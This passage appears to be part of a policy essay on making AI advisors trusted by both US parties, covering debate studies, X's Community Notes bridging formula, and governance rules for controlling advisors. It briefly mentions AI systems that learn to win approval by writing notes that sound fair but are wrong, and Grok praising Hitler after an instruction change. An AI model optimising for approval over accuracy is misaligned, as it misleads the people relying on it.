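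The other weakness is that factual verdicts can lower trust by themselves, as one did with citizen A in the deficit example. Leaving out recommendations would spare an advisor the kind of damage *Nature* suffered when it endorsed Joe Biden, but would not keep it from losing the trust of people who find its estimates implausible.

### Two advisors with opposite leanings

A company could offer two advisors that disagree instead of a single neutral one. Shiyang Lai and colleagues tested this idea in 2025 by having 2,500 participants evaluate information with help from versions of GPT-4o that had different political leanings. People did better and engaged more with the task when their assistant was partisan than when it was neutral. But they overestimated how much the neutral assistant helped and underestimated how much the partisan ones did. This gap between perceived and actual help closed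 when participants had two assistants, with leanings on either side of their own.

At least for a single assistant, people therefore trusted the less helpful advisor more, and a company that chose the advisor its customers rated highest would have given them that one.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested opposing AI advisors on Covid-19, a subject that divides the parties. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about Covid-19 and half sceptical, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two advisors argued opposite sides for three rounds and participants could question both. In others, a single advisor argued for a side chosen at random. The last two rows of the table combine figures that the researchers report separately for advisors that agreed and disagreed with the participant.

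| Advice | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Two advisors arguing opposite sides | 63% | 70% |
| One advisor, all sessions | 61% | 60% |
| One advisor, when it argued the true side | 62% | 84% |
| One advisor, when it argued the false side | 61% | 37% |

With two advisors, mainstream and sceptical participants both improved by about seven points, which is encouraging for a design meant to serve both sides. But the single advisor was designed to be wrong half the time. When it argued for the truth, people did much better than after hearing both sides. At these rates, a single advisor that argued for the truth more than about 70% of the time would help people more than the pair. The politically slanted chatbots in He and colleagues' study were right on 80–90% of headlines.

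A pair of opposed advisors therefore works more like insurance. It is somewhat less accurate than a good single advisor, but it prevents serious harm if the single advisor would have been bad. That protection could be worth the lost accuracy to citizens who disagree about whether the single advisor would be good, as Republicans and Democrats may.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar benefit on obscure scientific and technological subjects. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, only slightly better than chance, while a single advisor with an assigned side made no clear difference. Accuracy started low partly because the researchers arranged for about half the participants to begin with a mistaken belief.

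Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues measured whether the debates made Republicans and Democrats trust the advisors equally. The sessions in Rahman and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes per claim, far longer than most voters would spend. A debate also always gives the false side a capable advocate, so it shares some of the problem of false balance.

### Bridging

A system can also let people from both sides choose which answers it shows. Bridging means selecting content that people who usually disagree both approve of, as X does with Community Notes. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the formula that X's main algorithm uses to predict how a rater will rate a note:

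predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

- μ is a baseline for all ratings.
- i_u is the rater's generosity, since some people call almost everything helpful.
- i_n is the note's own helpfulness.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. As *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains, each is a position on a line with zero in the middle, so their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

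The algorithm searches for the values that best fit all the ratings. Whether a note is published then depends mainly on its note term, i_n, which has to reach 0.40. If a note is popular only with people who share its viewpoint, the product of the viewpoints explains its ratings and the note term stays low.

Suppose 90 raters come from one camp and 10 from the other. All 90 in the larger camp approve of note A, but nobody in the smaller camp does. In each camp, 80% approve of note B, which is 72 people in the larger camp and 8 in the smaller.

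| | Larger camp | Smaller camp | Plain average | Average with equal camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Note B | 80% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Note A ranks first in a plain vote, but note B ranks first when the camps are given equal weight. The larger camp can't change that second result by recruiting more members who think alike.

The formula produces the same ranking by a different calculation. If the larger camp is at +1 on the line and the smaller camp is at −1, Note A's ratings of 1 and 0 split into 0.5 that both camps share and a viewpoint of 0.5, which raises the rating in one camp and lowers it in the other. Note B has a viewpoint of 0, so all of its 0.8 is shared.

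This simplifies the real algorithm, which infers viewpoints from how people have rated notes. It has no list of who belongs to which camp and doesn't literally weigh two camps equally. It also has penalties that pull its estimates towards zero, so that a few ratings can't determine the result.

Those penalties keep many notes hidden. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that every note in effect starts with about nine imaginary ratings of zero. Suppose a note's real ratings average 0.6 after the algorithm adjusts for raters' viewpoints and generosity. With ten ratings, its note term would be about 6 ÷ 19 = 0.32, and it would need 18 ratings to reach the required 0.40. The study found 529,847 unpublished notes that met every requirement of the main algorithm except this one. An extra favourable rating from the note's own side can lower its score, because it makes the note look more partisan.

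Only about 9% of the proposed notes in Renault, Mosleh and Rand's data on X were rated helpful. X doesn't show the rest to the general public (*Auditing the Auditors*, 2026). Some deserve to stay hidden, but a slow or missing correction can't help people who have already read the post.

In a study of 1,810 Americans, Chiara Drolsbach and colleagues reported in 2024 that participants on both sides of politics trusted community notes more than simple warnings that a post was misleading. Most of the advantage came from the explanation in the note, so bridging may have contributed little. A fact-checker or chatbot that explained itself equally well might be trusted as much.

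AI could supply more notes. In July 2025 X began a trial that let developers submit notes written by AI, but human raters still decided which ones to publish. In an earlier experiment, Soham De and colleagues had a language model combine several existing notes on a post into one and choose the version that a varied group of raters seemed most likely to approve. Participants preferred the combined note to the best existing note 75% of the time.

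An AI that learns to win approval may write notes that sound fair but are wrong. Researchers who worked on X's trial acknowledged this risk in 2025 and warned that large numbers of AI notes could overwhelm the volunteers who rate them. Some users may stop using notes altogether. He et al. cite preliminary evidence that people used Community Notes less after the chatbots Grok and Perplexity became available on X.

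An AI company could have Republicans and Democrats rate drafts of an answer, then use bridging to choose between them. This would work best for wording. If both camps found one explanation of a tax cut clear and fair, the company could use it without changing the estimate. Bridging would work badly for choosing the estimate itself. The Congressional Budget Office produced two figures for the Senate's 2025 tax bill, each measured against a different baseline. A figure halfway between them might please more people, but it wouldn't be correct for either baseline.

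A deeper problem with bridging is that the algorithm holds back an accurate note if one camp rejects it, because its ratings look just like those of note A. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of notes in several languages, adds that bridging can't correct bias by omission, since people can't rate a note that hasn't been written.

Yet bridging still lets through some criticism that hurts one side more than the other. Most of the notes that pass on X are on posts by Republicans, even though a note needs support from both camps to pass. This is perhaps the best example of a design that gives unequal verdicts and still wins some approval from both camps. But that approval comes from people who chose to take part, and nobody has shown that Republicans in general will keep trusting the notes after years of such results.

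### Who can change the answers

An advisor's answers matter less if its owner can replace them overnight, as Musk did with Grok's answer about the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Rules about who controls an advisor can give the losing side fewer reasons to think someone rigged a verdict, though they can't make that side like it. Each rule in the table would have dealt with one earlier failure but not another.

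| Rule | Failure it could have prevented or exposed sooner | Failure it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Both parties appoint the head | Trump's nomination of his own budget deputy to lead the Government Accountability Office | Attacks on the Congressional Budget Office, whose director both parties' leaders had reappointed |
| Auditors from both parties get access | Greece's false deficit figures | Meta's decision to drop its fact-checkers |
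| Instructions and sources are public | A quiet change to a chatbot's answers | Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 |
| The advisor's forecasts get public scores | Critics' use of a few bad estimates to judge a whole record | The argument over which baseline to use for the 2025 tax law |
| The head has protection from dismissal | The firing of Erika McEntarfer | The Bureau of Labor Statistics' shortage of staff and money |

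Under joint appointment, neither party alone can choose who is in charge. For an AI advisor, the appointed board would also have to control the model, its instructions and the sources it searches, or the appointment would be mostly ceremonial. The main drawback is deadlock. The US Federal Election Commission has six seats, and no party can hold more than three. Most important decisions need four votes, which the commission has often failed to reach.

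Auditors from both parties would need to test the version of the system that the public uses, with the same instructions. Convovo's researchers could not be sure of this with Grok, because their requests carried hidden text. Party auditors also have an interest in finding bias and could publish only the worst answers. To limit this, the parties could agree on the questions beforehand and publish every result. A company would have to expose trade secrets to people it doesn't trust. The audit would also depend on the company's cooperation unless a law or contract required access.

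Most Americans say they value openness. In the summer of 2026, 71% told AP-NORC that an explanation of how information was gathered is extremely or very important to whether they consider it factual. Fewer said the same of including more than one viewpoint (63%), leaving out opinions (56%), or agreeing with the information (21%). Verification by an AI alone would persuade few people, since just 9% said they would be extremely or very likely to consider something factual because an AI had verified it.

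The features people say they want may not be the ones that change their minds. Still, published sources let a suspicious user check a claim without trusting the company. Marchal and colleagues recommend technical systems that record where an AI's information came from, which would also help auditors.

A company can easily publish its model's instructions, as Anthropic does for the Claude app. Musk's company xAI began publishing Grok's instructions in May 2025. In July it added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and within days the chatbot was praising Hitler. Publishing the line helped outsiders explain what had happened but did not prevent it. Published instructions also don't show what a model learned in training.

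Public scores would help people who judge an advisor by its record. The scores should show which party its errors favor, as well as how large they are. An advisor that overestimates the cost of every bill by 10% is inaccurate but treats the parties alike. If it overestimates one party's bills by 15% and the other's by 5%, its average error is still 10%, but the first party has reason to complain. An ordinary accuracy score would hide the difference. Scores take years to accumulate, though, and they can't settle arguments about outcomes that nobody can observe.

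Protecting officials from dismissal would not fully protect an AI advisor, because a president who dislikes its answers could cancel the contract, switch to another model or rewrite the instructions without removing anyone. A useful law would also protect the model, perhaps by requiring notice and the consent of both parties' appointees before any change. But AI improves so quickly that a model fixed for a four-year term would soon be out of date, and a protected model might have a real bias that needs urgent repair. A compromise would be to allow any update that passes a test both parties had already accepted.

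Forethought goes further and proposes that people commit to trusting a tool before they know its answers. The American record suggests that such promises are weak. Tom Price rejected figures from a budget director he had helped choose, and the Senate majority changed the baseline once the usual one became inconvenient. Most Dutch parties have kept going back to their planning bureau, but they have practical reasons to do so.

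The fifth premise therefore seems too strong for questions about values, where a neutral, well-explained answer can satisfy many people in both parties. It is more plausible for disputed estimates. Good design could remove some reasons for distrust, such as gratuitous opinions, secret instructions and one-sided control, but it can't stop a party leader from attacking an estimate that hurts the party. Nobody has tested whether these safeguards would keep the partisan gap in trust small after years of such attacks.

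There is also little sign that anyone powerful wants the stricter rules. Companies have no obvious reason to give rival parties a veto over their products, and a president gains more from an advisor he controls. Congress is a more likely sponsor. The 1974 law that created the Congressional Budget Office had support from both parties, passing the House 401 to 6 and the Senate 75 to 0.
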